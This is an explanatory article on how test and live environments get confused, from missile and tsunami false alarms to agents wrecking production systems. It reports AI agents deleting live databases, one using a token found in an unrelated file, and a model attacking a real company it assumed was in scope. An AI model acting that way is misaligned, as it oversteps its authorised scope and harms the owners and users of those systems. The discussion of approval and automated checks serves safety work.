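# Test and live environments getting confused in AI agent deployments

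## What test and live environments are, and how they get confused

Organisations that run software usually keep several copies of it. The live environment, also called production, is the copy that real users depend on, together with its data. A test environment is any setting where actions should not affect real users. People sometimes confuse the two. Well before AI agents existed, such mistakes sent false missile alerts to the public and cost trading firms large sums. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a terminal, a browser or a database. Agents have since deleted live databases while working on test tasks, and have broken into real companies' systems during what their operators had told them was a closed exercise.

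### The environments of a small online shop

Suppose an owner, a programmer and a part-time assistant run an online tea shop. The programmer writes changes on her laptop, in a development environment with a dozen invented teas and a database she can wipe whenever she likes, so customers don't notice when half-finished code breaks something. Once a change works, she moves it to staging, a close copy of the live shop on a rented server, for a last check before release. Staging can reveal faults that don't appear on her laptop, because the laptop's settings, network and database size differ from the live server's.

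For payments the shop uses Stripe, a payment company that offers its users sandboxes. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that should keep whatever runs in it from reaching anything outside. In Stripe's sandboxes, the programmer can create customers and payments without affecting the live shop or moving any money. The card number 4242 4242 4242 4242 simulates a successful Visa charge, according to Stripe's *Test your integration*. Sandboxes don't reproduce live mode exactly. According to Stripe's *Testing use cases*, the company's identity product performs no checks in a sandbox, and payment disputes follow a more complicated process in live mode.

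Two other kinds of test are drills, which test people, and evaluations, which test AI models. In a drill, the owner sends the assistant a message saying that thieves have stolen the customer records, and watches whether he calls the right people. The message has to look much like a real one, or the drill measures very little. An evaluation measures what an AI model can do or tends to do. If the shop wants an agent to handle refunds, the programmer can first give it invented complaints and grade the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes a run's transcript from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may write in the transcript that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

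All these settings become more useful as they become more like the live shop, but also easier to confuse with it. The US standards agency NIST addresses this problem through separation. Its *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* describes a separate test environment as physically or logically distinct from the operational one. The separation must be enough that test activity does not affect operations and operational information does not accidentally enter the test environment. An organisation without physically separate machines has to judge how strong the logical separation should be. NIST's criterion concerns effects and information, so two environments could meet it and still look identical on a screen.

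### How an agent works, and what it has to go on

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and returns the results. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the model plans and reasons, while the harness turns its output into actions and the results into new input. Bolin (2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness assembles a prompt, the text the model receives, from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools, which may take hundreds of calls.

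The model can tell where it is only from that growing text, which is called its context. Codex's message about the local environment gives only the current folder and the type of command shell. A separate message describes the sandbox, including its file permissions and network access. Neither message shows whether the database the agent connects to holds real customers' data, although a user can add a line that does. The agent can also investigate by listing files or querying the database, but the results are also text, and a good staging copy returns much the same text as the live shop. Codex condenses conversations that grow too long, so a user's early remark about the environment is lost unless the condensed version includes it.

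Tools need credentials, meaning passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder act on a system. A credential works the same way whether the model thinks the system is test or live. A sandbox may also not cover everything the agent can reach. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that comes with Codex, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing the state of agents' environments, likewise describes sandboxing as an optional feature that confines local tools, while an agent's environment also includes outside services. An agent can therefore run in a sandbox while one of its tools changes prices in the live tea shop.

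### Connection, label and belief

A shop that uses Stripe can view its payments on a web dashboard, which staff can switch to a sandbox. That switch doesn't affect the shop's own code, which sends Stripe a key with every request. Stripe notes that the key alone determines whether money moves. A programmer can therefore be looking at a page marked as a sandbox while her code, using a live key, charges real cards.

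When test and live environments get confused, the connection, the label and the belief do not all match. The connection is whatever the software actually reaches, such as a database, payment account or mail server, and it determines the consequences. The label is any mark that states whether a message, record, system or task is test or live, such as a banner, a server's name or a line in an agent's instructions. It stays the same when somebody later changes the connection. The belief is what the person or agent concludes from labels, habit and the wording of the task. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a paper on agents that run cloud infrastructure, lists confusing production with staging because of similar names as one of the ways such agents fail.

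An environment can be partly live and partly test. The tea shop's staging server might have its own database but still send mail through the live mail service. Stripe's older test mode shares some settings with live mode, so a change made under a test label can alter the real shop. Stripe advises users to assume that changes will affect live mode on any page that shows neither a notification about shared settings nor a test data banner. A particular command usually either reaches something live or doesn't, even when the staging environment as a whole can't be classed as live or test.

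### Four kinds of confusion

The programmer wants to check her refund routine, so she runs a script that refunds every order from the past month. Her dashboard shows the sandbox, but the script uses the live key, and several hundred customers receive real refunds for their tea. She mistook a live system for a test. Nolan (2026) reports a similar case in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation treated the live site as safe to delete, and a clean-up of duplicates destroyed the site's network, services and database, including years of course data. He recovered the data with help from his cloud provider. He later wrote that he had relied on the agent too much, and that letting it both make and carry out the changes had removed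 the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

Mistaking a test for a real event does no harm until somebody acts on the mistake. Suppose the owner runs her data-theft drill on a Saturday and forgets to warn a temporary assistant. The assistant believes the theft is real, closes the shop and writes to four thousand customers to say that thieves have their card numbers.

Test material can also leak into a live system even when nobody confuses the two systems. The programmer copies a new product list from staging to the live shop, and the list includes a placeholder called "Test tea, do not buy", priced at one penny. Thirty people buy it, and the shop's software handles it like any other product because none of the fields the software checks mark it as different.

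To prevent a repeat, she writes a script that runs each night and deletes every order containing the word "test". It removes the test orders, but it also deletes orders from customers who live in Test Valley, a district in Hampshire. The script has treated live orders as tests, and the shop may not find out until a customer complains that their tea never came. A real alarm can also be dismissed as a test if it goes off during a week of drills.

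Her script shows why it is hard to reduce all four at once. A filter strict enough to catch every test record will probably catch some real ones, and staff who treat every alarm as genuine will sometimes act on a drill. Each organisation has to decide which error it can better tolerate, and the choice will be different for a tea shop than for a missile-warning centre.

### "Is this real?" and "am I allowed to do this?"

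Authorisation is permission from someone entitled to give it, and a task's scope is the set of systems and actions that the task permits. Whether a system is live or a test system doesn't determine either. The owner may properly ask an agent to change prices in the live shop. But if the programmer has lent the staging server to an outside designer for a week, and an agent with another job there deletes the designer's pages, the agent has acted without permission even though no customer notices.

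An agent can correctly judge that a target is real and still misjudge whether it is in scope. In security exercises that were connected to the internet by mistake, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company as real but attacked it anyway, assuming it was in scope. Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Better evidence that the target was real could in principle correct Mythos 5's error, but not Opus 4.7's.

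How reliably access indicates permission depends on how carefully it was granted, but people are tempted to treat the two as the same because access is much easier to check. Stripe's newer sandboxes let an administrator invite someone to test without giving them any access to the live shop. Its older test mode gives each user the same role in the test and live environments, so a designer who needs to try out a page may also be able to change the live one, even if the owner didn't intend that.

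### What agents change

People make all of these mistakes without AI too, but a programmer who deletes a database by hand has at least typed its name and perhaps paused at a confirmation prompt. Agents often work without that pause. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes approval modes that range from confirming every action, through automatically approving low-risk edits, to full autonomy. It also names agents from several vendors, including Replit, Gemini CLI and Cursor, that have taken irreversible actions on production systems. According to *The Dev Environment Your Agent Treated as Production*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, an agent working on a staging task deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds, using a token it had found in an unrelated file.

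The token matters at least as much as the nine seconds. A person who finds a password in an old file will often wonder whose it is, but an agent that has run into an obstacle may simply use any key that removes it. What the agent can reach then depends on which keys people have left where it can find them, not on the task they gave it. Harmless keys are easy to supply. Stripe's *Sandboxes* includes instructions for coding agents, with a command that creates an anonymous sandbox and working keys without registration. But having a test key doesn't stop an agent from using a live key it finds in another folder.

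Even if an agent rarely mistakes a live system for a test, it is likely to do so at least once over enough runs. Anthropic runs each evaluation task several times because a model's output varies between runs, and an organisation may run an agent thousands of times. If the probability of this mistake is p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance over a thousand runs is about 63 per cent. The runs are probably not independent, though, because they share a model, usually a prompt, and any fault in the setup, so mistakes can cluster. Anthropic reports that four separate runs of Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for the same fictional one.

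Agents also lack the incidental cues that people use without noticing. The tea shop's programmer knows that she is on staging because she set it up on Tuesday, half the customers are named Mickey Mouse, and the owner, who always watches releases, is at lunch. Most of this never gets into the text that an agent receives. tianpan.co notes that a team may give staging and production different settings but the same prompt, in which case the model's context doesn't identify the environment. The agent starts each session with only that context. A new employee on the first morning knows about as little but will probably ask. An agent can ask too, but identical text in both environments gives it no reason to.

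## Marking messages and records as test or live

An agent that receives the same text in staging and in production could tell the two environments apart if the text were labeled as test or live. The label can go in the agent's prompt, but weather services, stock exchanges and banks have been labeling the messages and records that pass between machines for far longer. Their false alarms and lost records show several ways a label can fail.

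### One test message and its labels

On 27 February 2025 the National Tsunami Warning Center in Alaska, part of the US National Weather Service, sent coastal offices a routine test. The National Tsunami Warning Center's *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2025) has the word "test" twice in its headline and again in two lines of capitals, so a person could hardly mistake it. Software usually skips the sentences and reads a coded line near the top:

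`/T.NEW.PAAQ.TS.W.9004.250227T1730Z-250227T1830Z/`

The T at the start means test. A real warning has an O there, for operational. NEW means a new event, PAAQ is the centre in Alaska, and TS.W stands for tsunami warning. The next number identifies the event and begins with 9 for tests. The rest gives the start and end times. Apart from the T and the 9, the line matches a real tsunami warning, so a program that checks only for TS.W will treat the test as real.

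### Tests that looked like attacks

On 9 November 1979, the computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass raid. The US General Accounting Office reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that test data had entered the live warning computers by mistake. Senior officers held a threat assessment conference.

The false alarm came from software that simulated a Soviet attack, which NORAD was then testing, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The Archive calls newspaper reports that somebody had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer a distortion. Labeling tapes more clearly would therefore have done little good. NORAD instead spent $16 million on a separate site with a working equivalent of the warning system, so programmers no longer had to test on the live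 one.

The labelling of test messages mattered in June 1980, when NORAD's line checks produced false missile warnings. NORAD regularly checked its lines by sending command posts messages in the format of a missile warning, normally with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Only the zeros distinguished a check from a warning. On 3 June a faulty component replaced them with other digits, and the command posts received warnings of a mass attack. It happened again three days later. According to GAO, NORAD then switched its line checks to a standard communications test format. A corrupted check in that format would not be a missile warning.

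### The wrong tape

The Emergency Broadcast System let the US president address the country through ordinary radio and television stations. Each week an operator at the National Warning Center tested the teletype link to broadcasters. On 20 February 1971 the operator had three tapes, one for the test and two for real emergencies, according to the encyclopedia article *Emergency Broadcast System*. He sent one of the emergency tapes instead of the test tape. It ordered stations to stop their normal programmes and included the code word "hatefulness", which let them confirm that the order was authentic.

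The order was authentic in that it came from the right place with a valid code word, but there was no emergency. Code words protect against an outsider who sends a false order, but not against an insider who picks up the wrong tape.

They also made the mistake harder to undo. Blakemore writes for History.com that the centre tried six times to cancel the message but failed because staff couldn't find the right code word. A valid cancellation, with the word "impish", went out more than 40 minutes after the first message. The WTIC Alumni Site, run in memory of a former station employee, records that WTIC checked the alert, found it was an error and never switched to emergency programming.

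According to Hoffbeck (2020), investigators afterwards had the centre move the real tape from beside the test tape to a desk drawer five feet from the transmitter. The message and its label stayed the same, but an operator now had to walk to the drawer to make the same mistake.

### Labels that the receiving software missed

At about 8:30 a.m. on 6 February 2018, the tsunami centre sent its monthly test. People along the US East Coast, the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean then received a tsunami warning on their phones from the app of the private forecaster AccuWeather. They saw the word "test" only when they opened the warning.

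AccuWeather and the Weather Service disagreed about the coding. At midday AccuWeather (2018) said that the header contained the word "TEST" but that the codes read by computers were those of a real warning. According to infonews.ca's *The Latest*, the Weather Service replied that it had investigated and found the test properly coded, and that it was asking companies why some systems had not recognised the coding. In a second statement, AccuWeather (2018) changed its account slightly, saying that one element of the code indicated a real warning and another a test, and that its system had treated the message as real because people might have only minutes to escape.

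These accounts are easier to reconcile than either side allowed. A test that combines a real warning code with a test mark can seem correct to the sender and contradictory to a receiver. The Weather Service could also point out that thousands of systems decoded its tests correctly every month. But in June its spokeswoman admitted, in the Associated Press' *Vendor blamed for mistaken tsunami alert broadcast in Alaska*, that the agency had caused one of that year's false alarms by re-using a number. She didn't say which one, and blamed other companies' software for the rest.

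A test tsunami message set off a false alarm in Alaska on 11 May 2018. According to Radio World, the message carried the same three-letter code as a real tsunami alert and was marked as a test elsewhere. A vendor's server missed the test mark and passed the alert to the state's main relay stations, and other stations picked it up from them automatically. In AccuWeather's *Miscoded test Tsunami Warning wrongly distributed in Alaska and causes public concern* (2018), Daryl Herzmann, a systems analyst at Iowa State University, said instead that the centre's test went out twice and that the first copy broke off about halfway, before the test mark. The Weather Service at first gave a similar explanation, then withdrew it and blamed the vendor's decoding.

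The US alert system's weekly and monthly tests have their own codes. A receiver that doesn't understand one of these codes may do nothing, but the message contains no tsunami code for it to act on. However, such a test doesn't show whether a tsunami code would get through. The US communications regulator changed its rules to make tests with live alert codes easier and to require reports of false alerts (FCC, 2018).

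The National Weather Service kept its live event codes but made the test marks around them stronger. Its *Service Change Notice 18-94* (2018) specifies the initial T, event numbers beginning with 9, and a coded line near the top of the message, as in other alerts. If Herzmann was right about the broken copy, the line's new position might have prevented the Alaska alarm. The double marking was still in use in February 2026, according to the agency's *Public Information Statement 26-12* (2026).

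A similar failure reached financial websites on 3 July 2017, after US markets had closed early for a holiday. *Market Data Glitch Shows Tech Companies' Stock Prices Crashing* (Corvo, 2017) reports that at around 6:30 p.m. several sites showed Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and other companies at exactly $123.47 a share. Amazon appeared to have lost more than half its value. WatersTechnology's *Data Error Hits Nasdaq Tech Stocks on Key Finance Websites* reported 24 affected securities. Nobody traded at the false price, and Nasdaq's own website was correct.

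Nasdaq blamed the companies that redistribute its data. Its spokesman said in Bloomberg's *Nasdaq Stocks Show Wild Swings; Exchange Cites Third Parties* (2017) that it sends test data every day. On other days these companies evidently kept that data off their pages. The early close may have caused a filter that relied on the time of day to fail, though Nasdaq did not confirm this. Exchanges also have test symbols that belong to no real company, such as Nasdaq's ZVZZT, and a price of $123.47 under that symbol would not have alarmed anyone.

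### Real trades in the test range

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regularly asks brokers for records of who bought and sold a security. From May 1999 to April 2014, Citigroup's brokerage left real trades out of its answers because its software filtered them out as tests, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Citigroup Global Markets, Inc* (2016).

Citigroup gave its test trades branch codes from 089 to 100, and its reporting program excluded everything in that range. In 1998 the company ran short of numbers and introduced codes with letters, such as 10B and 10C, for real branches. The program compared codes one character at a time and sorted letters before digits, so it placed 10B and 10C before 100 and excluded those branches' real trades as tests. IBM mainframes sort characters this way. Most other computers put digits first, and on those the program would have reported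 the trades.

Citigroup's program omitted 26,810 trades from its answers to 2,382 SEC requests. The company found the error only when technical staff working on a large request for options data came across a wrongly omitted trade. It paid a $7 million penalty, partly because it then waited nine months to tell the SEC. One new control compares the number of trades that might belong in each answer with the number reported, and runs daily. This check would catch a wrongly excluded branch even if nobody suspected the branch codes.

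### A record with the wrong date

Software can also mistake an old record for a new event when nobody is running a test. On 21 June 2017, the US Geological Survey (USGS) sent out an alert for a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara, California. The alert described a real earthquake from 1925. Researchers had corrected its location in a database, and the notification software had changed the year to 2025, as the USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes* explains. Quakebot, a program at the *Los Angeles Times*, then wrote an article, which the newspaper published automatically and had to retract.

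A seismologist at Caltech, where the researchers worked, attributed the error to Unix time, according to Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California* (2017). Unix time counts seconds from the start of 1970, so a date in 1925 is a negative number. But a 32-bit count that wraps around shifts a date by about 136 years, which would have put the earthquake in 2061. The actual shift was exactly a century, which looks more like a two-digit year that some software expanded wrongly.

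CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report* notes that the notices carry a warning that no seismologist has reviewed them, but Quakebot published anyway. The BBC's *California earthquake alarm sounded* reports that few newsrooms reacted, because the notice had a date eight years in the future. Quakebot had the same date in its input, and a one-line check would have stopped it from publishing.

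### Why an item with no label should count as live

When a message arrives without a label, the receiver has to choose a default. Let p be the probability that the message is real, M the harm from ignoring a real one, and F the harm from acting on a test. Treating the message as live is the better choice when

pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p > F / (M + F).

If missing a real tsunami is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, the receiver should treat a message as live whenever the probability that it is live exceeds about 0.1 per cent. In most systems, the probability that an unlabelled message is live will be much higher than that, because people running a test know to label it, while live messages can come from anyone, including people who have never heard of the labelling rule.

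The default also affects how soon anyone notices a mistake. People questioned the tsunami alerts and the Nasdaq prices the same day because thousands saw them, but Citigroup's missing trades went unnoticed for fifteen years. A filter should therefore exclude only what it can identify as a test. Under that rule, Citigroup would have listed each test code, and trades coded 10B would have gone to the SEC because that code was not on the list.

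Treating unlabeled messages as live has a drawback when the message is an alarm. Under this rule, NORAD's officers would have taken the 1979 raid warning seriously, as they did, and GAO judged that the false warnings of that period nearly caused an international crisis. But officers who dismissed every unlabeled warning would also dismiss a real attack. "Live" therefore has to mean that the consequences may be real, not that the receiver should take the most drastic step available. NORAD's conference allowed officers to take the warning seriously while checking it.

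AccuWeather applied the rule to contradictory labels as well as missing ones. That is defensible when there are only minutes to act. But its own managers warned that repeated false alarms make people doubt real warnings, so each false alarm increases F and weakens the case for the default. It would be better for the sender to stop issuing messages that software can read as either test or live.

A default for unlabelled messages sometimes doesn't help or gives the wrong answer. The 1971 message was labelled live, so the default would not have applied. The 1925 earthquake would have counted as live, although its date was impossible. Two dozen companies with the same share price should raise doubts about any price feed, whatever its label. Plausibility checks don't need labels, and checks for impossible dates and identical share prices would have been easy to add.

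### Which labels a receiver can ignore

Other fields put the label in different places. The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), an international format for emergency alerts, and HL7 version 2, a format for exchanging patient data between hospital systems, both require a status field in each message. Payment companies issue separate test and live keys. In 2016, the Ethereum blockchain adopted EIP-155, a proposal that puts a network's number into each signature. Two internet standards documents, RFC 2606 from 1999 and RFC 5737 from 2010, reserve names and addresses for tests and examples. The table ranks these labels from hardest to easiest to ignore.

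| Label | Exact form | If the receiver pays no attention to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain identifier (EIP-155) | 1 for Ethereum's main network, 11155111 for the Sepolia test network | The signature does not match on any other network |
| Payment key | Stripe's secret keys begin with `sk_test_` or `sk_live_` | The provider cannot process the request, because the key identifies the account |
| Reserved names and addresses | Names ending in .test, .example or .invalid; 192.0.2.x and two similar blocks | On the public internet, nobody is at the other end |
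| HL7 processing code | P for production, T for training, D for debugging | A practice patient enters the real records |
| CAP status | Actual, Exercise, System, Test or Draft | The alert goes out |

The two status fields come last because a message still works without them. A receiver that ignores the field still has a complete alert or patient record and can act on it. Making the field compulsory does help, because careful software can then reject a message that lacks it. CAP also separates exercises, in which named participants should respond, from technical tests, which everyone should disregard, a distinction the tea shop's data-theft drill would have needed.

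Before EIP-155, the sender of an Ethereum transaction signed six items, including the recipient, the amount and a serial number. EIP-155 adds the network's chain identifier and two zeros to the signed data. The receiving computer works out who sent a transaction from the signature and the signed data. If a computer on the main network checks a test transaction using its own network's identifier, it gets a different sender, almost certainly one with no money. EIP-155 left the older signatures valid, so a transaction without an identifier could still take effect on the main network.

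Reserved names rank lower because they depend on everyone following a convention. A company can set up its own machines under .test, and RFC 5737 only advises network operators to block the reserved addresses. But unlike the other labels, a .test name prevents a made-up business from having the same web address as a real one. In one AI security exercise, the fictional company shared a real company's name.

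None of these labels protects against a sender who attaches the wrong one. The tea shop's refund script contained a live key, and the 1971 operator could have made his mistake with any of these labels.

### An agent's message through three systems

Suppose the tea shop's agent is testing refunds in staging. It sends a message with five fields: the action (refund), the order number (1187), the amount (£24), the customer's email address and the status (test). The first system, a queue, stores all five and passes them on. The second converts messages into the format used by the shop's payment company. That format has no status field, so the converter copies only the other four. The payment company, the third system, receives an order to refund £24.

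The converter drops the status from both test and live refunds. If the payment company assumes that unlabelled refunds are tests, it pays none of them, and the shop learns from complaints that real customers got nothing. If the company assumes they are live, the shop loses £24 on the test refund but can see the payment on its next statement. The second mistake is cheaper and easier to find.

She could make the converter reject any message with a field it doesn't recognise. The test would then stop with an error at the point where the label would have disappeared. Or the agent could send a different action, "test refund", which the converter has no rule for. An email address ending in .invalid would keep the confirmation from reaching a customer, but it wouldn't stop the payment.

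A test key may not prevent real refunds in this chain, because the agent gives its key to the queue and the key may never reach the payment company. If the converter logs in to the payment company with its own live key, the refund is real whatever the agent sent. The programmer could give the converter both keys and let it choose by the status field, but the protection would again depend on a field that software can drop. A second converter for staging, which holds only the test key, doesn't have to read the field.

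## Showing operators which system they are in

A converter that holds only a test key can't send a real refund, no matter which system anyone thinks it is in. But people who run alert systems and databases usually need access to more than one system, so they have to know which one they are using. Official reports describe in detail what happened when an operator in Ontario and another at the software company GitLab mistook one system for another, and when an officer in Hawaii mistook a drill for an attack.

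### A nuclear alert sent during a routine test

Ontario's emergency operations centre warns the public through Alert Ready, Canada's national alert system, which has a live version and a training version. According to the Government of Ontario's investigation, duty officers test both at every shift change. An officer logs in to the live version to check that it is reachable, then logs out. The officer then logs in to the training version and sends a practice alert, which stays within the system.

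On the morning of 12 January 2020, an officer logged in to the live version, believed they had switched to the training version, and sent a ready-made message about the Pickering nuclear power station. At 7:23 a.m. people in Ontario received an alert about an incident at the plant.

The officer could have told the two versions apart by their background and font colours and by the words "live" and "training" on the screen. The live version also displayed prompts saying that a real alert would go out, and asked for the officer's password again before sending it. But the same password opened both versions, both could be open at once, and they used the same message templates, with no word such as "exercise" to mark practice messages. The officer had about six weeks' experience and was working a seventh day in a row.

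The officer saw the mistake immediately, but the correction took 108 minutes. A supervisor said to follow the cancellation procedure, but the other officer on duty wasn't sure what it was. The centre had a written procedure for ending an alert sent in error, but nobody mentioned it that morning, and it had no message template. Pelmorex, the company that runs Alert Ready, told staff that the alert had expired and advised against a second one, which it thought would undermine public trust. Supervisors then debated whether a second alert should interrupt broadcasts as the first had. They had draft wording at 8:10 and approval at 8:43, and the officer sent the correction at 9:11. Meanwhile, news of a brief, unrelated power loss at the plant had left senior officials unsure whether something had really happened there.

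### A drill that one officer took for an attack

The officer who sent a missile alert to the whole of Hawaii on 13 January 2018 probably meant to send it. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) set out the events for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. The night supervisor at the state's emergency agency ran an unannounced missile drill on the incoming day shift. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the night shift, so was not there to supervise it. At 8:05 a.m. the night supervisor phoned the day shift's officers, posing as the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between, contrary to the agency's script, it included "this is not a drill".

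The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that they had heard that sentence but not the word "exercise". The agency's software listed test and live alerts in one drop-down menu, behind one login. The officer chose the live missile alert. The software showed the same prompt it used for tests, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and the officer clicked yes. The alert went out at 8:07.

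FCC staff could not interview the officer, and at first they left open whether the officer had believed the attack was real or had clicked on the wrong line. Oliveira (2018), who investigated for the state, recorded in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* that everyone else in the room heard "exercise" clearly, and that colleagues said the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. The FCC's final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, accepted that the officer believed the threat was real. The officer's accurate memory of "this is not a drill" supports that reading. Whether the officer believed the threat matters for the choice of defence, because a clearer menu helps an operator who clicks on the wrong line but not one who thinks a missile is coming.

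Hawaii's correction took 38 minutes. Staff cancelled the alert at 8:12, but a cancellation only stops further transmission, so people who already had the alert on their phones saw nothing new. For the next 15 minutes staff called counties and broadcasters and posted on social media. From 8:27 to 8:31 they discussed what kind of message to send and consulted FEMA, the federal emergency agency, which Oliveira found they wrongly believed they had to do. Once they got through, FEMA agreed within 45 seconds. Creating and issuing the correction took the last 14 minutes. The lack of a prepared message therefore delayed the correction far more than the unnecessary call, which added a few minutes at most. According to Oliveira, the state agency's planners had already pointed out that it needed an "all clear" message.

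### The wrong one of two live servers

GitLab hosts code and project records for programmers. In January 2017 it kept the records that users worked with on a primary database server, db1, and a copy on a secondary server, db2, which was ready to take over if db1 failed. On the evening of 31 January, db2 fell so far behind that engineers had to empty it and copy everything across again. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains that the copying program then waited for db1 to start sending data, without showing a message. This is normal, but GitLab's instructions didn't mention it.

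A GitLab engineer suspected that earlier attempts had left files on db2 and set out to delete its database folder again, but he ran the command on db1. He noticed within a second or two and stopped it, but only about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB was left, according to GitLab's first account, quoted by InfoQ (2017). According to GitLab's working notes, copied by zph (2017) in *Database Incident*, he had been changing settings on db1 earlier that night and had already said he was about to stop work because it was late. The site was down for about 18 hours, and users lost some six hours of changes.

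Neither server was a test system, but only db2 was disposable at that moment. An engineer who moves between staging and production has to keep track of the same difference.

### What each defence would have done

Separate logins, which Ontario introduced afterwards, would probably have stopped the Pickering alert, though only at the last step. The officer had good reason to be in the live version at the start of the test, so a second password would not have kept them out of it. But before sending the alert, they would have typed the training password, and the live version would have rejected it (unless the browser had filled in the right one). In Hawaii, an officer who believed the attack was real would still have logged in to the live system. GitLab's engineer had work to do on both servers and would have had both passwords.

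The Pickering screens already had distinct colours and warning prompts. Those cues may have prevented mistakes on other mornings, but an officer who goes through much the same prompts every shift can easily stop reading them. In its notes, GitLab proposed a red command prompt for production and a yellow one for staging, but db1 and db2 would both have been red. It also proposed showing each server's full name, but the engineer would still have had to notice a single digit in `db1.cluster.gitlab.com`. A colour used only for the primary would have helped him more.

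Oliveira recommended that Hawaii use a prompt asking whether the officer wants to send a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert". This would help against a misplaced click, but the wording of the drill needed fixing more urgently. KCUR's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018) reports that the FCC advised agencies to drop "This is not a drill" from their exercises.

The password at Pickering confirmed who was sending the alert, but not where it was going. Some software instead asks the operator to type the target's name. If GitLab's engineer had been asked to name the server he was about to empty, he would have typed "db2", and the software could have refused to run the command on db1. A prompt saying "type db1 to continue" would have been weaker, because he could have copied the name without thinking. If asked which system they were using, the Pickering officer would have typed "training", and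 the software could have blocked the alert. Hawaii's officer would have typed "live", and the alert would still have gone out. GitLab considered guarding its delete command but decided against it, since data can disappear in many other ways. It worked on clearer prompts and better recovery instead.

When an operator sincerely believes something false, the only defence that works is requiring approval from a second person who doesn't share the belief. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told the US Senate that a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert, because only one officer thought the attack was real. At Pickering, a colleague on duty knew of no nuclear incident but did know that a test was under way, and might have approved a "test alert" without checking which version was open. The GitLab command would also have looked correct to a reviewer, because the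 plan was to delete a database folder and the command's text would have been the same on either server.

Preparing a correction message in advance doesn't prevent a false alert, but it would have removed most of the delay in correcting both of these. The correction has to go out over the same channels as the alert. Pelmorex told Ontario's staff that a quieter kind of alert would not reach phones, radios or televisions directly, so many people frightened by the first message would never have seen it. Pelmorex's worry about public trust seems misplaced here, since people who learn from the news an hour later that the alarm was false have more reason to distrust the next one. Hawaii and Ontario have both since prepared correction messages. For a deleted database, the equivalent is a tested backup. GitLab's notes list five backup or replication methods, none of which was working properly, and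 the company recovered from a copy that an engineer happened to make for staging six hours earlier.

### Which defences carry over to an agent

Separate credentials carry over best to agents, because they limit what an agent can do even if it is wrong about which environment it is in. Colour doesn't help a model that reads only text. Even GitLab's longer server names might not reach an agent, because harnesses often return a command's output without the command prompt. The environment's name would have to be in the output itself or in the agent's instructions.

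Typed confirmation loses most of its value when the operator is an agent. It slows a person down for a few seconds, and some people notice their mistake in that time. An agent told to "type the database name to confirm" has the name in its context and can supply it in the next call. PocketOS's live database was deleted without any confirmation step, but requiring a typed phrase would probably have delayed the agent only briefly. Confirmation might still work if the answer came from someone other than the agent. A programmer could enter "staging" in the harness before the task starts, and the harness could compare that with the actual connection before each deletion.

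The remaining check is approval by a person. Suppose the tea shop's agent asks, "Run refund.py?" The owner can't tell from this whether money will move. She could judge a request that said, "Refund 340 orders, £8,160 in total, through the live payment account. You cannot reverse this." The word "live" must come from the connection, because if the agent writes the request and wrongly believes that it is in staging, it will ask permission to refund 340 test orders, and she will agree.

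Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how the content of an agent's request affects whether people approve it. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55 per cent of the bad requests. Those who saw the exact details of the action approved 43 per cent, and those who saw the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps approved 33 per cent. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, plus a sentence stating the combined effect, and approved 24 per cent, though the difference between these two groups could be due to chance. The fuller requests also took about twice as long to judge, and people turned down slightly more of the legitimate ones. None of the tasks tested whether people could tell staging from production,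 but the problem is similar because the reviewer has to judge an effect that the command doesn't show.

Most approval requests for agents still look like "Run refund.py?". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files.

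### Approval fatigue

People who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the coding agent's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. Rejecting a plan shows that the user read it, even if they only wanted a different design.

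Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

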